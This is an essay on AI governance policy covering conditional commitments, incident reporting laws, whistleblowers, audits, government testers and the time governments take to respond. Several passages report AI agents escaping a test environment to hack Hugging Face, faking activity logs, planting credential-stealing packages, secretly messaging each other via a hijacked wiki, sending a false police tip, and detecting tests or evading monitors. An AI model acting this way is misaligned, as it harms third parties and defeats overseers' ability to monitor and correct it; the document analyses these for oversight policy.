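| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Information | Confidential reports to the government, published safety policies and, later, independent audits |
| Whistleblowers | Federal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Testing | A permanent legal basis and more money for CAISI, and support for independent testers |
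| Security | Detailed voluntary standards to prevent theft of models, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts |
| Staff | Better pay, faster hiring and a reserve of private experts for emergencies |
| Definitions | Agencies decide which models a law covers, so that they can update the definition quickly |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only after it has decided on a federal policy |

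Some of these measures would cost companies very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear the larger cost. Winter and Bullock write that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing could still be worth a thousand times its cost.

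A return of a thousand times the cost is plausible only for very effective measures. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5 per cent chance of working, and the catastrophe it aims to prevent would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. To be worth a thousand times its cost, the programme would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if it worked. To break even, it would have to cut the chance by only 0.02 points. These figures support generous spending, but governments would still have to choose between good and bad programmes.

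Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list because governments can abuse them. As an example, they say the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Their caution is reasonable, but an agency without such powers might discover that a model was dangerous and have no legal way to stop its release until Congress passed a law. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could adopt conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

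### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such conditional rules for AI, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, its developer must not release it or continue development until certain safeguards are in place.

Karnofsky's main example of a trigger is a model whose advice could give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it. Tests can underestimate a model's abilities, so Karnofsky suggests the safeguards could start when a model comes close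 to the trigger.

People who disagree about the future can support the same commitment. Those who expect dangerous models next year will expect strong safeguards then, while those who think such models will never exist will expect companies to pay for little more than tests. Companies also learn which safeguards they need to develop and can start work on them early.

Anthropic was the first company to adopt a policy of this kind, in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with producing better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But the company found its triggers far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests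 did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and developers had more powerful models by the time the trial ended. The company had meanwhile introduced the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) defends the change, which Karnofsky led as an Anthropic employee. Under the earlier commitment, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to slow down or stop while its competitors continued. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but concluded that binding commitments were harder to get right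 than he had believed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if it would be dangerous.

Triggers set by governments would reduce this pressure. A developer would have less to fear from crossing a threshold if its competitors had to follow the same rule, and independent testers would have less reason than employees to report a convenient result. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run and that regulation would have to follow.

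An "if-then" law would still have to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. If the government had to prove danger before acting, it might wait through several generations of models. If the developer had to prove safety, as Anthropic in effect required of itself in May 2025, the law would be close to controlling AI in advance. Two governments could therefore both adopt "if-then" laws and have very different policies.

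Triggers can also lose support by the time a model reaches them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI if models seemed to deceive people or pretend to share their developers' goals. Models have since done or nearly done everything on its list. People may have become used to behaviour that should have alarmed them, or the commitment may have been a bad one that would have stopped AI for problems developers could manage. A legislature that writes triggers today cannot be sure whether people will wrongly ignore them or whether they will stop AI unnecessarily.

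### Resilience

Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broader set of defences. They expect AI to transform society and highly capable models to be widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse and accidents, which they call resilience, instead of relying mainly on controlling the models.

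To prevent a biological attack, for example, a government could try to keep dangerous advice out of every model, but it could also restrict access to the materials an attacker needs. Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie paper that strict enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might stop even an attacker with expert help. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that trying to stop the spread of AI models is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

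A government has more reason to invest in resilience if it doubts its ability to detect danger, because resilience is most valuable when monitoring is poor. Suppose the government in the illustration could halve the harm, from 100 to 50, by spending 1 on resilience. The expected cost of weak monitoring would then fall from 7.8 to 5.3, close to the cost of early control. The expected cost of good monitoring would rise slightly, from 2.85 to 2.9.

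Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that AI's effects on society depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. If so, harms that require many organisations to adopt AI should develop slowly enough for governments to notice and respond. This argument applies less to terrorism or hacking, because one person can misuse a model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

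They do want early warning, particularly of AI that could automate AI research. In one of their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat such tests regularly, because they think AI is advancing much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. A government might expect automated research too soon if it looked only at the easily checked tasks, or be surprised by how much AI could already do if it looked only at the open-ended ones.

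Governments have invested little in resilience. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the US federal government does badly, and officials find it easier to justify interventions against AI companies than across society. The essay warns that if governments keep neglecting resilience, they will have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

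### Would light measures stay light?

Libertarians have reason to doubt that the burdens of radical optionality would remain negligible. Winter and Bullock want to begin with reports and then add audits, which they admit are slightly more burdensome. An agency that could update the definition of a frontier model could also extend it to smaller companies. California's legislators probably put the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 to reassure start-ups that the law would not be extended to them, and Winter and Bullock criticise the threshold because officials could not have changed it quickly. As a compromise, the law could let an agency update the technical definition but exempt companies below a certain size.

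Frontier developers have less to fear from growing paperwork, which would probably still cost little compared with training their models. The greater risk to them is that a capable agency would use the information it gathers to justify restrictions. Bullock replies that if the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies would be better off with a government that could target it well.

### Who would pay to prepare?

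Governments may not fund preparations until a crisis occurs. Winter and Bullock write that almost everyone says they support more testing, yet Congress has treated a bill to create a federal testing programme as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart. Britain created it without first suffering an AI catastrophe, so governments can prepare in advance, but most frontier developers are based in the United States.

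This problem is serious because one half of radical optionality is easier than the other. A government can avoid heavy regulation by doing nothing, but hiring experts and building secure information systems takes money and political effort. A government that adopts only the easy half ends up with something close to permissionless innovation. If building capacity takes years, as Winter and Bullock assume, money that arrives after a crisis will be too late to help with that crisis.

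A shortage of experts would also weaken pre-emptive control. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the risk that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. An agency that cannot evaluate models for monitoring cannot evaluate them for licences either, but a licensing law would stop releases while the agency struggled, whereas a monitor-first law would let them continue.

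### Is the argument convenient for industry?

The interviewer in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future* put another concern to Bullock, that his approach suits industry. AI companies would rather file reports than need licences. When the Biden administration proposed its reporting rule, none of the companies it would have covered objected to the basic idea, and some leading developers have asked for mandatory audits. Their support does not make the policy wrong and may make useful laws easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that the policy would restrain them when restraint would cost them money.

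Winter and Bullock do not want to leave that decision to the companies. They argue that businesses put their shareholders' interests first, and that an industry group could not force a reckless member to obey its standards. Anthropic's experience supports their argument, since it took its commitments seriously and still gave up the most demanding one. Companies would show their intentions better by supporting triggers that the government could enforce against every developer, with independent experts deciding when a model had crossed them.

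## What can a monitoring government see?

A trigger is useful only if somebody finds out that a model has reached it. Governments learn about frontier models from what developers publish, incident reports, developers' employees, outside auditors and government testers. Until recently, most of this was voluntary. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027.

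### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

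The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

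The law holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, so a company that promises little has few commitments it can break. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

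Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published what it promised to. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It would have been much harder for the group to show that a published assessment was careless.

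### Incident reports

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; five or 15 days under a voluntary code |
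| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely copies California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline and gives a new office the power to write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law. An amendment cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

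The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as "large". The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents but sets no penalty for failing to do so. A young company could use investors' money to train a very capable model well before its revenue reached the $500 million threshold.

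What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

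A foreign government could therefore steal a leading model, and the developer would often have no duty to tell California. Only the fourth category does not require harm, but the developer has to judge whether the risk has increased.

California learned of a summer 2026 attack by OpenAI's models because the company chose to publish an account of it. During an internal test of hacking skills, the models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part. The state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

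OpenAI reported the attack to the European Commission, but European law did not clearly require this. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model most responsible for the attack. But a second OpenAI model involved went on sale during the attack, which probably brought the incident within the Act.

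In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI did not report it, and LawAI thinks this may be partly because the definition is unclear.

In a third case, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this activity, not OpenAI or the Commission. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because the law requires a report "without undue delay".

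There are hardly any official figures on how well these systems work. California's first annual count of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no report filed so far. The count will contain only anonymous totals. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers missed serious incidents or did not report them, or that the definition excluded them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

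The information may also reach the wrong government. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to federal agencies but does not have to. The law does not authorise it to warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. The office can also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's, even if the federal rule does not require them to report to the state. New York's office will have a similar option, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This option saves companies from reporting twice, but a state that used it would depend on the federal government to share what it learned.

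### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company has hidden or failed to recognise as serious. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell the employee who complained each month what they have done in response. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

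These protections are strong, but they cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, San Francisco Public Press, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and comes across a danger by accident may not qualify. Older California law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a danger need not involve a violation. For example, if a model showed alarming abilities while the company fully followed its own weak framework, the engineer would have nothing illegal to report.

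New York's law has no equivalent to the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, which the privacy association IAPP lists among the main differences between the two laws. This matters less because many frontier researchers work in California. But a federal law that replaced SB 53 without these protections would affect most of the people in a position to speak up.

### Outside auditors

SB 53 asks large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. Illinois has the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier developers, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. California has since passed two laws that prepare for audits. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. The draft Great American AI Act also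 provides for audits.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why it matters who sets an auditor's terms. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their detailed account of the agents' behaviour included messages the agents left for one another and parts of activity logs the agents had faked. A regulator would also have needed to know whether the company responded properly to the first signs of the problem, which the agreement excluded.

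An audit required by law could still have this weakness if the company chose the auditor and negotiated the questions. Auditors who depend on a few clients have reason to keep them happy. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning the auditors, or at least by listing questions that no company may exclude.

### Government testers

The American testing centre, which was called CAISI at the start of 2026, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the American budget would pay for 40 people and the British one for about 320, with nothing left for computing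 power.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | about $80 million |
| Power to demand an unreleased model | none | none |
| Power to stop a release | none | none |
| Main source of access | agreements with developers | agreements with developers |

CAISI has also lost staff and leaders. In April 2026 the government appointed a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of models, and in August Congress began to ask why.

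In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more attention and money. It could also get worrying test results sooner to someone with the authority to act on them. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are acting on its results or suppressing them.

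The British institute has more money but depends on foreign companies for access to their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until American officials had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

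Both companies launched their models on 22 September, so British testers could presumably still have used them as ordinary customers. But they would have lost the chance to find problems before release, and perhaps to test versions with weaker safeguards, which can reveal more about what a model can do. Britain could pass a law requiring access to any model a company wants to sell there. But the developer might then have to choose between a British law and a request from its own government, and the United States is the larger market.

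The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. A car regulator can buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's cooperation, and AI testers can do the same once a model is on sale. To test a model before release, they need the developer's consent or a legal power. If releasing the model would spread the danger, testing is most useful before release. Executive Order 14409 adds a classified benchmark for American testers, but taking part remains voluntary.

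### What tests can miss

Even a tester with full access sees a model under particular conditions for a limited time. After release, customers connect it to search engines, other programs and other models, and they find ways of prompting it that the testers did not try. A model that cannot plan a complicated attack in one conversation may manage it with software that breaks the work into steps and checks each one. In its code of practice, the EU tries to deal with this by asking developers to report results for a "fully elicited" model, meaning one that testers have pushed to do as well as it can. But nobody can be sure that testers have found the best method, especially for tools that do not exist yet.

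Tests also often miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every million requests. A tester who makes 1,000 typical requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it. If customers make 100 million requests a day, it happens about 100 times. Skilled testers improve their odds by concentrating on requests that seem likely to cause trouble, but that works only for kinds of trouble they have thought of.

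Some of the riskiest use of a model may take place inside the company before release. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If a developer reports quarterly and makes assessments throughout the quarter, the state receives each one about 45 days after it is made, on average. LawAI points out a more serious weakness: the duty covers only the assessments a developer decides to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by examining its internal models less thoroughly.

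A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. The card also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Unlike ordinary error, this problem does not shrink with more testing. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Testers will see it break instructions in 0.4 per cent of cases, a fifth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.4 per cent. Testers could instead make the tests more realistic, or examine records of real work, where the model has less reason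 to behave differently. Developers hold those records, so a government would need permission or a legal power to see them.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters less for some dangers than for others. A model that gives correct instructions for making a pathogen clearly has the knowledge, whether or not it recognised the test. But failing a test of dangerous skills, or passing a test of obedience, is less reassuring if the model may have known what the testers were looking for.

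### How long did it take to notice a false police tip?

Detection lag is the time between a danger arising and the government learning of it. In a minor incident in Philadelphia, the lag was two months. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the incident in a report on 9 October, as one of several unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during its evaluations and internal use. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

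The lag was therefore about 60 days. It includes the time Anthropic took to find out what its model had done and then to tell the police. A legal deadline shortens only the second part. If a company takes 60 days to discover an incident, under California's 15-day limit the government might not learn of it until day 75. New York's 72-hour limit, counted from discovery, would bring that forward to day 63. Halving the time to discovery would save 30 days, compared with the 12 days saved by New York's shorter deadline.

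Neither deadline would have applied, even if New York's law had been in force. The tip injured nobody and was not close to a catastrophic risk, and a small model may fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's disclosure therefore went beyond what SB 53 seems to require.

The police had the tip from the first day, but they apparently had no way of telling that an AI had sent it. Information is of little use to a government if officials cannot recognise it. A convention that AI agents identify themselves to the websites they visit might have helped, although an agent that was already ignoring its limits might ignore the convention too.

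One case cannot establish a typical lag. A large attack would probably be discovered sooner, since victims notice when their systems fail, whereas nobody notices a false tip in a spam folder. But any average of the known cases would leave out incidents that are still undiscovered, which have the longest lags. OpenAI's agents were active on the disused German wiki for two months, which suggests that the Philadelphia delay was not a fluke.

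Two months is a long time in AI development. A developer that finished a new model every 90 days would be two-thirds of the way to the next one by the time officials heard how the last one behaved.

### Making monitoring more reliable

Several sources of information reveal more dangers than one, but the gain is smaller if they all fail together. Suppose incident reports, audits and government tests would each reveal half of all dangers, independently of one another. Together they would reveal 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Now suppose that all three rely on the company, and so all fail in the 30 per cent of cases where it has hidden the danger or failed to notice it. The combined rate falls to 0.7 × 87.5, or about 61 per cent. That is roughly the detection rate of weak monitoring in the earlier illustration, where weak monitoring did worse than early control.

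The most valuable improvements therefore rely less on what a company notices and chooses to tell. LawAI proposes a detailed set of these for California. Developers would report events that anyone can observe, such as a model evading its controls, an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of an unreleased model, whether or not anyone was hurt. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including small and unreleased ones. Companies would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they couldn't avoid reporting by failing to look. They would also report near misses, and tell the state within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level in their last quarterly report.

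Wider reporting would produce more reports, many of them trivial. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, treats how to sort them as one of the main decisions California faces. The work looks manageable, because most reports would presumably take only an hour to review. At that rate, if ten developers each sent 50 reports a month, the state would need about three full-time reviewers. If every report needed a day's investigation, it would need 25 people, some of them with skills that AI companies pay very well for.

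Not all of the improvements require new duties for developers.

| Step | Does it need a binding rule on developers? |
|---|---|
| More money and staff for government testers | No, only a budget |
| Publishing the testers' results | No, the government can decide to do it |
| Warning other developers about a shared weakness | No, but the agency may need legal authority |
| Lenient treatment for companies that report promptly | No, the regulator can offer it |
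| Reports of observable events and near misses | Yes, if reluctant developers are to be included |
| Procedures for detecting incidents, and keeping the evidence | Yes, for the same reason |
| Access to models before release and during internal use | Yes, unless every developer consents |
| Audits whose scope the company cannot restrict | Yes |
| Power to demand records and testimony | Yes |

Voluntary reporting can work while companies think it is in their interest. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to Brussels although it was unclear whether it had to, and it has promised its own framework for disclosing incidents. In August, it also asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). But a company can change its mind, and the incidents that most need reporting are those that would embarrass it or delay a release.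 Leniency helps encourage companies to report them. Aviation authorities protect people who report mistakes from punishment, and LawAI suggests that the EU could adopt a milder version for AI developers. Leniency is worth more to a company that would otherwise face a penalty, so it works best alongside a binding duty to report.

Some opponents of heavy regulation accept mandatory disclosure. AEI, a think tank, criticised the White House's plan to vet models, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Disclosure requirements are compatible with monitoring risk instead of controlling it in advance.

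California may soon go beyond that. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting and for independent testing at every stage of training and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These would mainly let the state see more, as long as a poor test result did not automatically block a model. The document also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown, which is a response to danger, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which could restrict a developer before anyone had detected a specific danger.

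## Can a government act in time once it detects danger?

The response lag, the time between a government learning of a danger and its measures taking effect, can be very short. In June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went offline on the day the US government acted on a suspected danger. But most laws and regulations take months or years.

Legal scholars discuss this delay as part of the pacing problem, in which law lags behind technology. The idea dates back at least to 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the time that customs and laws take to adjust to inventions. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to establish the modern version. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technology was developing ever faster while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing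 down. He described legislatures as often gridlocked, courts as slow, and regulation as "ossified", meaning that rulemaking is so laborious that agencies avoid making or revising rules.

Marchant described how slow lawmaking leaves some problems under increasingly obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight. Slow lawmaking therefore weakens both policies in this dispute, because a government that controls AI in advance may end up with outdated rules, and one that waits for danger may have no rule in force when the danger arrives.

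A fast agency can still lack a mandate to act. *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (ASU News, 2018) reports Marchant's view that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which includes a chapter by Marchant, also has contributions from others on anticipatory governance, codes of conduct for scientists and an international framework agreement.

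### What has to happen after detection

A government usually has five things to do before its response has any effect.

1. Agree that the evidence is good enough.
2. Find a law that lets it act, or pass one.
3. Write the measure.
4. Defend it in court.
5. Enforce it.

Any of these can stop the response altogether. In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to require their staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The federal workplace safety agency published an emergency rule 57 days later. An appeals court suspended it the next day, another court revived it in December, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it because the majority thought Congress had not authorised such a broad public health measure. The agency wrote the rule quickly, but four months after the announcement the government still had no working requirement. Courts could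 also block an AI agency that stretched an old law to cover a new danger.

Enforcement can add further delay even when nobody sues. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later.

### How long does each kind of measure take?

Legislatures can pass a law within weeks of a shock, but they can also take years. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. After Lehman Brothers collapsed, it took 22 months to pass its main reform of financial regulation, and agencies then had to write hundreds of rules to carry it out. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, while the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years after the Commission's first proposal. Three years is a plausible estimate for a contested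 law, but the actual time could be much shorter or longer.

A US agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites public comments and responds to them before it issues the final rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found an average of about two and a half years for economically significant rules. The average was almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency, and over four years for rules that began with an advance notice, an extra round of consultation before the draft.

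Public Citizen started counting when an agency first listed a rule on its official agenda, so its figure leaves out the time officials spent deciding they needed one. A major rule must wait another 60 days to take effect, according to GAO.

Agencies may issue emergency rules without a comment period if they have "good cause", such as a natural disaster or public health emergency that makes consultation impracticable. The vaccination rule suggests that even an urgent, complicated measure takes about two months to write, though a simple one could be quicker.

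**Executive orders.** A presidential order can take effect the day it is signed, but it cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, and many orders only tell agencies to start work. President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023. The Commerce Department did not propose its rule requiring frontier developers to report regularly until September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Courts can also block an order quickly, as a judge did in 2017 when he halted Trump's first travel ban a week after it was signed.

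### How much changes during the lag?

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a lag of *L* months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the AI computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, quarterly sales grow by about 8 per cent during a 30-day review and 16-fold during a three-year legislative process.

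Other measures of AI are growing faster. Epoch AI also finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

| Lag | Example | Computing power sold (9 months) | Largest data centre (7 months) | Length of coding tasks (4.5 months) |
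|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | A short review | 1.08 times | 1.10 times | 1.16 times |
| 2 months | An emergency rule | 1.17 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | California's SB 53 | 2.5 times | 3.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2.5 years | An agency rule (Public Citizen's average) | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |
| 3 years | A contested statute | 16 times | 35 times | 256 times |
| 4 years | An agency rule (GAO's average) | 40 times | 116 times | 1,600 times |

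These trends may not continue. Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, computing power would grow fourfold over three years instead of 16-fold.

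Computing power is also only a rough measure of danger. Developers use many of their chips to serve customers, not to train better models. They also keep getting more from the same chips, which partly explains why the length of coding tasks that models can complete is growing faster than sales of computing power. Most importantly, danger does not rise smoothly with computing power. A model either can or cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, so the last 8 per cent of growth might add a great deal of danger even if an earlier 16-fold increase added little. Defenders also benefit from more computing power. A model that finds flaws in software is a threat until companies fix those flaws, but it also helps them do so.

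The formula is more useful for deciding where to save time. Suppose a government takes two months to detect a danger and three years to respond. Halving the detection lag would reduce growth over the total delay only from about 19-fold to 17-fold. If the government could instead respond in a day, halving the detection lag would nearly halve the total delay. Better monitoring therefore helps a government much more if it can already act quickly.

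### How much time is left?

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to take over AI research, after which progress might become much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

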